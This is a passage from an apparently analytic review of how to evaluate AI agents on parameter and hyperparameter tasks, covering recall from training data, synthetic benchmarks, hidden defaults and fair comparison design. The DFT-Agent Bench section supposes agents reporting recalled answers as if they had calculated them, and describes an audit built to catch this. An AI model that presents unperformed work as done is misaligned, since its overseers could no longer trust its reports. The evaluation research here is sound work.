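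Inventing all the documents avoids such contradictions. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) presents RIKER, which fills a database with made-up facts about leases, tenants and sales staff, then uses templates to turn them into documents. The database serves as the answer key and keeps the documents consistent, so the agent who closes a lease in one document also appears in the matching field report and staff evaluation. Roig tested 33 models, using more than 21 billion tokens. When Roig generated four separate collections and ran four models on each, the accuracy of the best models varied by less than 2 per cent and the ranking stayed the same. An evaluator could therefore replace a leaked collection with a new one and still compare the results.

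RIKER also asks about people and contracts that don't exist, so any specific answer must be invented. In the test with the shortest documents, Qwen3-Next-80B answered 91.4 per cent of the questions about single documents correctly, but invented answers to 40.9 per cent of the questions about things that don't exist. GLM-4.5 scored 93.6 per cent and invented none. A test based on a manual for a fictional solver could do the same by leaving a common setting out of the manual and asking for its value. The share of answers giving the conventional value would show how readily a model falls back on convention.

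Fictional documents can show whether an agent can read a manual, but not whether it would use the manual's value over a remembered one, because the agent has no remembered value that conflicts with them. In Roig's view, a system that fails on invented documents will fail on real ones, but a system that passes may still fail in practice.

Rewording a question is the easiest way to change it, since it needs neither new documents nor new answers. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* tested this on 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. GPT-4o wrote a paraphrase of each question and an indirect version that described the key people or things instead of naming them. Average accuracy across six models was 61.5 per cent on the original questions, 56.4 per cent on the paraphrases and 54.5 per cent on the indirect versions. In law and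 ethics, the indirect versions lowered accuracy by 19.8 points.

These figures are shaky. Each subject had only about 17 questions, and GPT-4o scored 8.9 points higher on its own paraphrases than on the originals. The results by subject imply an average of 66.0 per cent on the original questions instead of 61.5, which would make the drop for indirect versions 11.5 points instead of 7.0. Indirect questions are also harder because the model first has to work out what they refer to.

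A more basic limitation of rewording parameter questions is that the remembered value stays correct. An evaluator can ask about GROMACS by name or about "the molecular dynamics program first developed in Groningen", and the default time step is 0.001 picoseconds either way. A fall in accuracy would suggest that the model depends on familiar phrasing, but steady accuracy would show only that it recalls the value under several descriptions.

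### Unnatural problems and odd premises

An altered problem can be so artificial that failing it means little. Suppose an evaluator edits the GROMACS manual to give a default time step of 0.003 picoseconds, and the agent answers 0.001, the real default. The agent may have ignored the manual and relied on memory, or it may have noticed that the manual was wrong, which many engineers would want it to do. A test that marks this answer wrong rewards agents for accepting an odd premise.

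Evaluators can avoid much of this problem by choosing changes that happen in real work, such as a finer grid or a different material. Wan and Zhu took their altered states from documented cases of the same kind of problem, and Huang and colleagues screened their modified formulas for scientific plausibility. For a software default, the evaluator could present the manual as documentation for a company's modified version of GROMACS. The new default would then be correct for that program, and the agent would have no good reason to overrule it.

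Another answer is to leave the odd premise unstated, so that the agent has no instruction to follow. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes a world in which force produces velocity instead of acceleration, so F = mv replaces F = ma. The model has to infer this rule from 12 plain observations, for instance that a block moves at full speed the instant a steady pull begins. However, the test also imposes an artificial restriction by forbidding words such as "velocity" and "gravity" anywhere in the response, even in a sentence denying that they apply, so a model could understand the physics and still fail for using a forbidden word.

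An unaltered control also helps. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) includes a scene that follows the ordinary laws alongside scenes that each change one law. If an agent fails in the ordinary scene too, the format is probably at fault. Gu and colleagues make a similar argument for their parallel collections. When a model fails a test made only of invented material, the reasoning may be too difficult, or the model may lack background knowledge that it normally uses.

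*DiscoverPhysics* (2026), by contrast, argues that most alterations are too mild, because earlier interactive physics benchmarks mostly shift the parameters of well-known laws and so leave the conceptual part of discovery largely untested. Its own simulated worlds have hidden particles, extra dimensions and forces that change over time. The criticism is fair for tests of scientific discovery, but mild changes suit parameter questions well, because engineers often have to adapt a familiar setting to a slightly unfamiliar case.

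A high score on well-designed variants is good evidence that an agent can derive settings, but it doesn't show that the agent derived them on the original questions. An agent may recall the time step for the standard cavity and calculate it for an unusual one, as a sensible engineer might. Evaluators should therefore base claims about derivation on the variants.

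## How recall distorts comparisons between agents

Recall raises some agents' scores more than others'. It would matter less if it raised every score by the same amount, because the better agent would still come first. Recall also hides differences between agents, even when they have memorised exactly the same things.

### A simple model of the score

Suppose an agent recalls a share r of the answers and finds or works out a share s of the rest. Then

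score = r + (1 − r)s.

| Agent | Recalled, r | Found among the rest, s | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72 |

Two agents, A and B, have the same base model, but B has better search. B scores 20 points higher on the questions that need searching but only 8 points higher overall, because both agents get the other 60 per cent right from memory. The ranking is still correct, but it is harder to establish because only 40 of every 100 questions can separate the agents. An evaluator therefore needs two and a half times as many questions as they would on a benchmark without recall.

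C has a different base model, which recalls fewer answers from its training data. C is better than A at finding the answers it can't recall, but still scores 4 points lower. To match A's score, C would have to find 66 per cent of those answers.

C isn't necessarily better at searching than A, though. It finds 42 of the 70 answers it searches for, but those 70 probably include some easy ones that A can recall. Suppose A recalls every answer that C does, plus 30 more. If C finds 27 of those 30, it has found only 15 of the 40 that neither agent recalls, while A has found 16. To compare how well they search, an evaluator has to look at the questions that neither base model can answer alone.

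The model also assumes that an agent which remembers an answer still gives it after searching. The large losses with blocked search in *LiveBrowseComp* suggest that this assumption can fail. In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe errors that come from the tool-calling procedure itself, and a check they added at run time recovered only part of the loss. If a share q of the remembered answers survives searching, the score becomes rq + (1 − r)s. With q = 0.9, A scores 0.70 and C 0.69, but with q = 0.8, C leads by 0.66 to 0.64.

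Some published results suggest that recall distorts comparisons between agents. The ranking of agents changed somewhat when *LiveBrowseComp* replaced familiar questions with recent ones. GPT-5's memory also seems to have hidden a gap between retrieval methods on the original HotpotQA questions, which Liu and colleagues rewrote with SeedRG. Angulo and colleagues cite a controlled experiment on machine translation in which contamination inflated the scores of a model with 8 billion weights about 2.5 times as much as those of a model with 1 billion. A comparison on contaminated questions could therefore favour a large model over a small one by more than its ability warrants.

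### A default credited to the model

The program around a model can also supply the familiar value, and the model may get the credit. *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues, 2026) found this in agents that choose hyperparameters, the settings of a machine-learning method, such as the number of decision trees to combine. Earlier work had credited language models with a "warm start", meaning that they seemed to propose strong settings within a few attempts because of what they had learned in training.

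The agent in this study was based on Claude Haiku. At each step, the model received a description of the dataset, the best settings so far and the history of attempts, and proposed one new configuration. Before the first call to the model, the program always scored a fixed default, a random forest of 100 trees with a maximum depth of 16.

Rodrigues and colleagues compared the agent with random search and with two statistical optimisers, TPE and Gaussian-process optimisation, which use earlier results to choose the next settings. They ran each comparison on eight standard datasets with five random seeds. They scored each configuration by cross-validation, training on two thirds of the training data and testing on the remaining third, in rotation. They kept 30 per cent of each dataset separate for a final test. The table gives the best cross-validation accuracy found so far, in per cent.

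| Configurations tried | Language-model agent | Fixed default alone | Random search | TPE | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.7 | 88.7 | 83.7 | 86.7 | 86.3 |
| 3 | 89.0 | 88.7 | 87.1 | 87.7 | 88.0 |
| 5 | 89.0 | 88.7 | 88.2 | 88.7 | 88.3 |
| 12 | 89.1 | 88.7 | 89.2 | 89.5 | 89.3 |
| 40 | not run on all datasets | 88.7 | 90.0 | 90.1 | 89.9 |

After one configuration, the agent was 2 to 5 points ahead of its rivals because it started from the default, which scored 88.7 per cent. The model had not yet proposed anything, so this lead is not evidence of its expert knowledge. The default's score changed by no more than 0.01 points when the researchers swapped in six other base models. Over the whole run, the model's own proposals added 0.40 points in cross-validation. They gave no detectable improvement on the held-out data, where the difference from the default was −0.01 points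 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.22 to 0.19).

Rodrigues and colleagues then started random search from the same default. The agent led by 0.20 points after two configurations, had lost that lead after five, and trailed by 0.37 points after twelve.

In this experiment, a programmer had written the default into the code, so no model recalled it. The study therefore isn't evidence of memorisation, but it shows that people comparing agents can easily credit a model with a value that came from somewhere else. The same mistake is possible with parameter questions if only one agent's prompt contains notes on standard settings. The prompt of Kumar's OpenFOAM agent contains such notes.

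The researchers recommend giving classical search a sensible default instead of paying for a language model. That advice fits Claude Haiku better than it fits the strongest models they tried. On seven of the eight datasets, tuning hardly improved on the default. On the eighth, called vehicle, random search reached 82.4 per cent on held-out data, while Haiku kept proposing reasonable settings close to the usual ones and reached 73.3, about the same as the default's 73.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.7-max both reached 82.0 per cent. Their cross-validation accuracy after 12 proposals, averaged over all the datasets, was 89.9 per cent, compared with about 89.7 for TPE with the same default, inferred from the published figures. GPT-5-chat reached only 75.1 per cent on vehicle, so using a large recent model isn't enough to get the better results, and one dataset is too little to explain them.

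### The same starting point for every method

In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of the hidden default by starting every method from the same default settings. They used autoresearch, a program by Andrej Karpathy in which an agent tries to improve the training of a small language model. The score is the number of bits the trained model needs per byte of unseen text, so lower is better. Karpathy's own settings, which served as the starting point, score about 0.991. Each trial lasted five minutes. Every method had 24 hours of computing time and ran three times.

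Most methods could change 14 settings within fixed ranges, but one agent could instead rewrite the training code. Centaur, the researchers' own hybrid, used a language model to propose 30 per cent of the trials and CMA-ES, a classical optimiser, to propose the rest.

| Method | Best score (lower is better) | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 0.9873 | 56% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 16% |
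| TPE | 0.9768 | 11% |
| Qwen3.5-27B choosing the 14 settings | 0.9904 | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B rewriting the code | 0.9814 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 rewriting the code | 0.9770 | 5% |
| Centaur with Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9763 | 15% |
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 17% |

Qwen hardly improved on the default when it could only choose settings. On average, it changed them about a seventh as much between trials as TPE did, which explains why it almost never ran out of memory. A model that recalls conventional values would behave like this, but so would one that stays close to the best configuration in its prompt. The researchers had also switched off Qwen's reasoning mode. Centaur shows the same tendency to stay near the default. When Qwen proposed 80 per cent of the trials instead of 30, the score worsened to 0.9902, though this is based on only two runs.

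Ferreira and colleagues conclude that rewriting the code narrows the gap to classical methods without closing it, even with a frontier model. But the gap for Opus 4.6 is only 0.0002, while the standard deviation between runs was 0.0027 for Opus and 0.0019 for TPE, so the result is better described as a tie. They didn't test Opus on the 14 settings alone, so we can't tell from the experiment whether it would have stayed as close to the default as Qwen did.

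Newer agents do move away from default values. *Large Discovery Models* (2026) describes an agent that reached about 0.956 on autoresearch by reading its own logs and inventing new components for the model. Adding a statistical model to guide the search brought the score to 0.934. The set-up differs from that of Ferreira and colleagues, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the agent clearly did more than reproduce the usual settings.

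Giving two agents the same default isn't enough for a fair comparison if one also inherits notes. In an autoresearch experiment in *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), a new agent that received an earlier agent's memory file started at 0.977 instead of the default's 0.998. It would have a large lead over an agent without the file before either had run a search of its own. That lead would be real, and useful to someone who has the file, but it wouldn't show that the new agent is better at finding settings.

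### Whether agents use their results

An agent that runs experiments may still be relying on what it learned in training. *ContextEval*, a student project by Isayama, Apsay and colleagues at UC San Diego with a Honda research laboratory, tested how well GPT-4o-mini could tune machine-learning models on four tasks. The researchers started it from good, middling and poor settings and varied what its prompt contained. It improved quickly from poor settings but barely from good ones, and it didn't consistently beat random search.

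Extra information seldom helped. Showing the model its last five results instead of only the latest one made the final settings worse on all four tasks. Stating the permitted ranges cut the number of out-of-range proposals on one task from 243 to zero, but had no consistent effect on final results. The researchers suggest that the model moves settings towards ranges typical of its training data and can't do much more than that. They also point out that any method has less room to improve when it starts from good settings, and they tested only one small, old model. Even so, if two agents receive different information, a difference in their scores may reflect that information, as the researchers warn.

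*Greedy Is a Strong Default* (2026) reports a similar pattern with XGBoost, a popular method that combines decision trees. All its agents settled on trees 5 to 7 levels deep with moderate values for the other settings, and the first proposal produced most of the total improvement. The paper attributes this to knowledge from training. It also takes the fact that a second model family did no better as a sign that the search space has little room for further improvement. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because models from different companies have learned from much the same tutorials.

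A direct way to check whether an agent uses its experimental results is to shuffle them, so that each outcome is paired with the wrong experiment. Gupta, Hartford and Liu did this with open-source models on genetic and molecular experiments in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*. The agents did just as well as with the true outcomes, so they had evidently been choosing experiments without learning from the results.

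Results for stronger models are more encouraging. *OPT-BENCH* (2026) reports that GPT-4o beat random search 18 times to 2 on machine-learning tasks, and credits this to the model's use of its trial history. On combinatorial problems, which involve arranging discrete choices, GPT-4o lost to random search 4 to 6. A good first guess could also beat random search, so the machine-learning result would be more convincing with a shuffled control. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) concludes from work on code optimisation that feedback helps when a model knows a lot about the subject and can do harm when it knows little.

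*LLMZero* (2026) provides better evidence that a strong model uses feedback. Its agent adjusts the settings of reinforcement learning while a model trains. The agent scored 61.5 per cent on the test when given the full set of measurements from training, but 49.5 when given only the reward. The paper also shows how much the score depends on the base model. In otherwise identical agents, Opus 4.8 scored 61.5 per cent, Sonnet 4.6 scored 55.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39.5, which is below the 44.0 that the default settings scored without any search. A comparison of two search programs with different base models could easily measure only the difference between the models.

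### Bare and engineered agents on materials calculations

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DFT-Agent Bench*, kept the base model fixed and changed the program around it. Their tasks use density functional theory, the kind of calculation VASP performs, in a free program called Quantum ESPRESSO. The main set has 245 tasks of four types: relaxing a crystal structure, calculating its electronic structure, finding how its energy changes with volume, and calculating its elastic tensor, which describes how it resists stretching or shearing. The researchers calculated the reference answers themselves and checked them against published values where they could.

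The bare agent had four general tools, for writing files, running commands, reading output and submitting a result. The engineered agent had dedicated simulation tools, automatic checks of input files, a store of domain knowledge, a helper for calculations that fail to converge, and a final verification step. Each agent ran separately with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.8.

| Tasks | Effect of engineering, DeepSeek | Effect of engineering, Opus |
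|---|---|---|
| Electronic structure | +0.08 | +0.11 |
| Relaxation of magnetic materials | +0.17 | +0.17 |
| Elastic tensor | 0.18 → 0.40 | 0.62 → 0.59 |
| Fixed set of 100 tasks | 0.71 → 0.88 | +0.10, to 0.88 |

The researchers reran both DeepSeek agents on the fixed set with frozen code. The gain of 0.17 over 100 paired tasks is very unlikely to be due to chance. Both agents use the same base model, so the gain can't come from one model recalling the standard settings better. The Opus figure is weaker evidence because it compares new runs of the engineered agent with the best of several older runs of the bare one.

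The 0.17 may still be larger than a typical gain. The 100 tasks were not a random sample, and the published files don't include the rule for choosing them. On the easier relaxation and volume tasks, both agents scored around 0.9 or higher, so engineering could add little. The elastic tasks show that the value of engineering also depends on the base model. DeepSeek's bare agent wrote analysis code that got the sign of the stress wrong, an error the engineered agent's fixed procedure may have prevented. Opus didn't make that error and gained nothing from the engineering. The experiment compares complete agents, so it can't show which component helped.

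The engineered agent also had an experience store, a searchable record of methods from earlier runs, which was off in the main comparison. Liu, Yang and colleagues tested the store separately on 21 tasks and found no detectable benefit, with scores 0.03 higher when it was off. A modest benefit remains possible because the test was small. Repeated runs of the same electronic-structure task had a standard deviation of about 0.15. If the 21 tasks varied as much and each had one run per condition, the standard error of the average difference would be 0.15 × √2 / √21 ≈ 0.05, and the 95 per cent interval for the store's effect would run from about −0.12 to +0.06. The agent also kept its other domain knowledge when the store was off, so this was not an empty-index test.

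Many crystals in the benchmark are well known, so an agent might report an answer recalled from training data without calculating anything. To address this kind of recall, the scoring included an audit of every run. The audit checks that Quantum ESPRESSO ran, every required calculation finished, the run took a plausible time, and the agent had no network access. A run that fails any check scores zero, so an agent can't get credit for a curve through seven points if only three of the seven calculations finished.

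The audit voided 26 of 1,648 runs, or 1.6 per cent, and 20 of those would otherwise have scored at least 0.85. Most had an incomplete set of calculations or lacked the program's completion marker. Some were voided for clerical errors, including six perfect results from the engineered Opus agent that scored zero because it had named the wrong log file. The low rate suggests that agents rarely invented calculations, but an agent that recalls the usual energy cutoff and then runs the calculation properly passes every check.

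Liu, Yang and colleagues can't rule out that the models saw parts of the benchmark in training, because some of its structures, reference values and working conventions come from long-public sources such as the Materials Project. They therefore ask readers not to take high scores as clean evidence of scientific discovery. In one case, the agent also lost marks for using better judgement than the conventional calculation behind the answer key. The reference for cobalt oxide came from a standard method that distorts the crystal in a way a common correction removes. The agent recognised the distortion as unphysical, refused to submit it and scored zero.

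### Designing a fair comparison

Evaluators first have to decide whether they are comparing models or complete agents, a distinction Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) draw in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*. To compare models, an evaluator changes only the model and keeps the prompts, tools, memory, environment and budget the same. To compare complete agents, an evaluator lets each developer choose all the parts, so the result can't show which part made the difference. The paper likens this to motor racing, where a test bench compares engines but a lap time also depends on the car, driver, tyres and strategy. A firm buying an agent may care only about how well the complete agent performs.

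A claim that one agent searches better than another is sound only if both agents use the same base model and have equal access to everything that isn't being compared, including default values in the code and notes from earlier runs.

Next, the evaluator separates the questions on which the usual value is right from those on which it is wrong. This can be done before running any agent, by submitting the usual value to the grader for every question. Altered versions of the same questions can supply the second group, so that both groups cover the same software. Each agent then answers every question twice, once with its full index and once with an empty one as a control. Each agent needs its own control run because agents with the same base model can still have different tools and different instructions about refusing.

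In the following invented results, two agents share a base model and answer 100 questions of each kind.

| Correct answers (%) | Agent D | Agent E |
|---|---|---|
| Default right, full index | 90 | 92 |
| Default right, empty index | 82 | 60 |
| Default wrong, full index | 52 | 66 |
| Default wrong, empty index | 20 | 18 |

Over all 200 questions, E leads by 79 to 71 per cent. The size of that lead depends on how many of the questions have the default as their answer. If 80 per cent did, the lead would shrink to about 4 points, and if only 20 per cent did, it would grow to almost 12. When an evaluator reports a single average, their selection of questions has in effect determined the size of the lead.

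E's retrieval gain on the default questions is 32 points and D's is 8, yet the two score almost equally well with a full index. Since they have the same memory, E probably has instructions that make it refuse when its search finds nothing. Counting refusals would show whether it does. Retrieval gain alone would make E's search look far better than it is on these questions.

On the other questions, E gains 48 points and D gains 32, a difference of 16. To find out whether this could be chance, the evaluator calculates for each question

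d = (E with full index − E with empty index) − (D with full index − D with empty index),

where each term is the share of repeated runs that gave the correct answer. The average of d is the difference between the two gains. If d has a standard deviation of 0.6 over the 100 questions, the standard error is 0.6 / √100 = 0.06, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 4 to 28 points. E's documents help it more, though the evidence leaves open by how much. If many questions depend on the same manual, the evaluator should resample whole manuals instead, which usually gives a wider interval.

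Testing each agent's gain separately does not show whether the gains differ, because one may be statistically significant and the other not, even when the two are nearly the same size.

The repeats matter because an agent's score can vary between runs. In *DFT-Agent Bench*, scores varied more between runs of the same task than the average gap between agents on the same tasks, and the researchers recommend at least three repeats before comparing results on single tasks. Averaging three runs reduces a standard deviation of 0.15 to about 0.09. For agents that run experiments, a condition with shuffled results, as Gupta and colleagues used, would also show whether the agent learns from its results.

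If the agents must have different base models, their gains are harder to compare, because a model that remembers less has more room to gain. In the earlier example, A gained 16 points and C gained 42, although they may have searched equally well. The evaluator can restrict the comparison to questions that both agents miss without documents. The evaluator should use one set of control runs to select those questions and another to measure the gains. Otherwise, if an agent missed a question by bad luck, its later success on that question will look like a benefit of the documents.

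### Reporting what was controlled

Readers can judge a comparison only if they know how it was made. The disclosure form of Angulo and colleagues is meant to accompany each published score. It has four fields:

- **Strata:** results for separate groups of questions, with the number of questions and the uncertainty in each. For parameter questions, the natural groups are those where the default is right and those where it is wrong.
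- **Elicitation budget:** the harness and its version, the budget, the number of attempts and how the evaluator chose among them.
- **Contamination controls:** for each of their five types of contamination, whether the evaluator controlled it, did not control it, doesn't know, or considers it inapplicable.
- **Regeneration:** whether others can produce fresh questions with a published procedure.

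Evaluators can answer "unknown" on the form because outsiders can't inspect the training data of commercial models. For a benchmark built on the GROMACS manual, an evaluator could honestly enter "not controlled" for derivative contamination. Readers couldn't tell from that entry how much recall contributed to the score, so it would help to add the accuracy with an empty index.

Two outside coders checked 41 documents, which were developers' reports on their own models, benchmark papers and third-party reports. Of the 38 left after exclusions, 39 per cent gave full results by group, 13 per cent fully described the elicitation budget and 11 per cent stated whether the questions could be regenerated. None addressed all five types of contamination. None of the 12 developers' reports gave full results by group, compared with 63 per cent of the benchmark papers.

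These percentages are uncertain, because the coders often disagreed. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On the 29 documents in the main analysis, it ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 across the eight categories, with a median of 0.21. When one coder assessed some documents a second time, kappa between the two sets of answers was 0.84.

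Pooling all the categories raises kappa to 0.46, but only because mixing categories with different typical answers lowers the agreement expected by chance from 0.693 to 0.554. Observed agreement, with partial credit for near misses, is 0.759 either way. Angulo and colleagues therefore rely on the separate figures for each category.

Kappa is low for some categories simply because hardly any document mentioned them. That harmless explanation doesn't apply to results by group, where the coders gave the same code to only 45 per cent of the documents, or to acquired contamination, where they often disagreed about whether the category applied at all. The researchers have since replaced the vague parts of their instructions with explicit rules, but haven't tested the new rules.

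Evaluators who fill in the form about their own work should find it easier than the coders did, since they know which harness they used. But they could also make mistakes or exaggerate, and the form cannot verify their answers. One of the researchers' own sample records lists acquired contamination as "controlled", although their new rules require "unknown".
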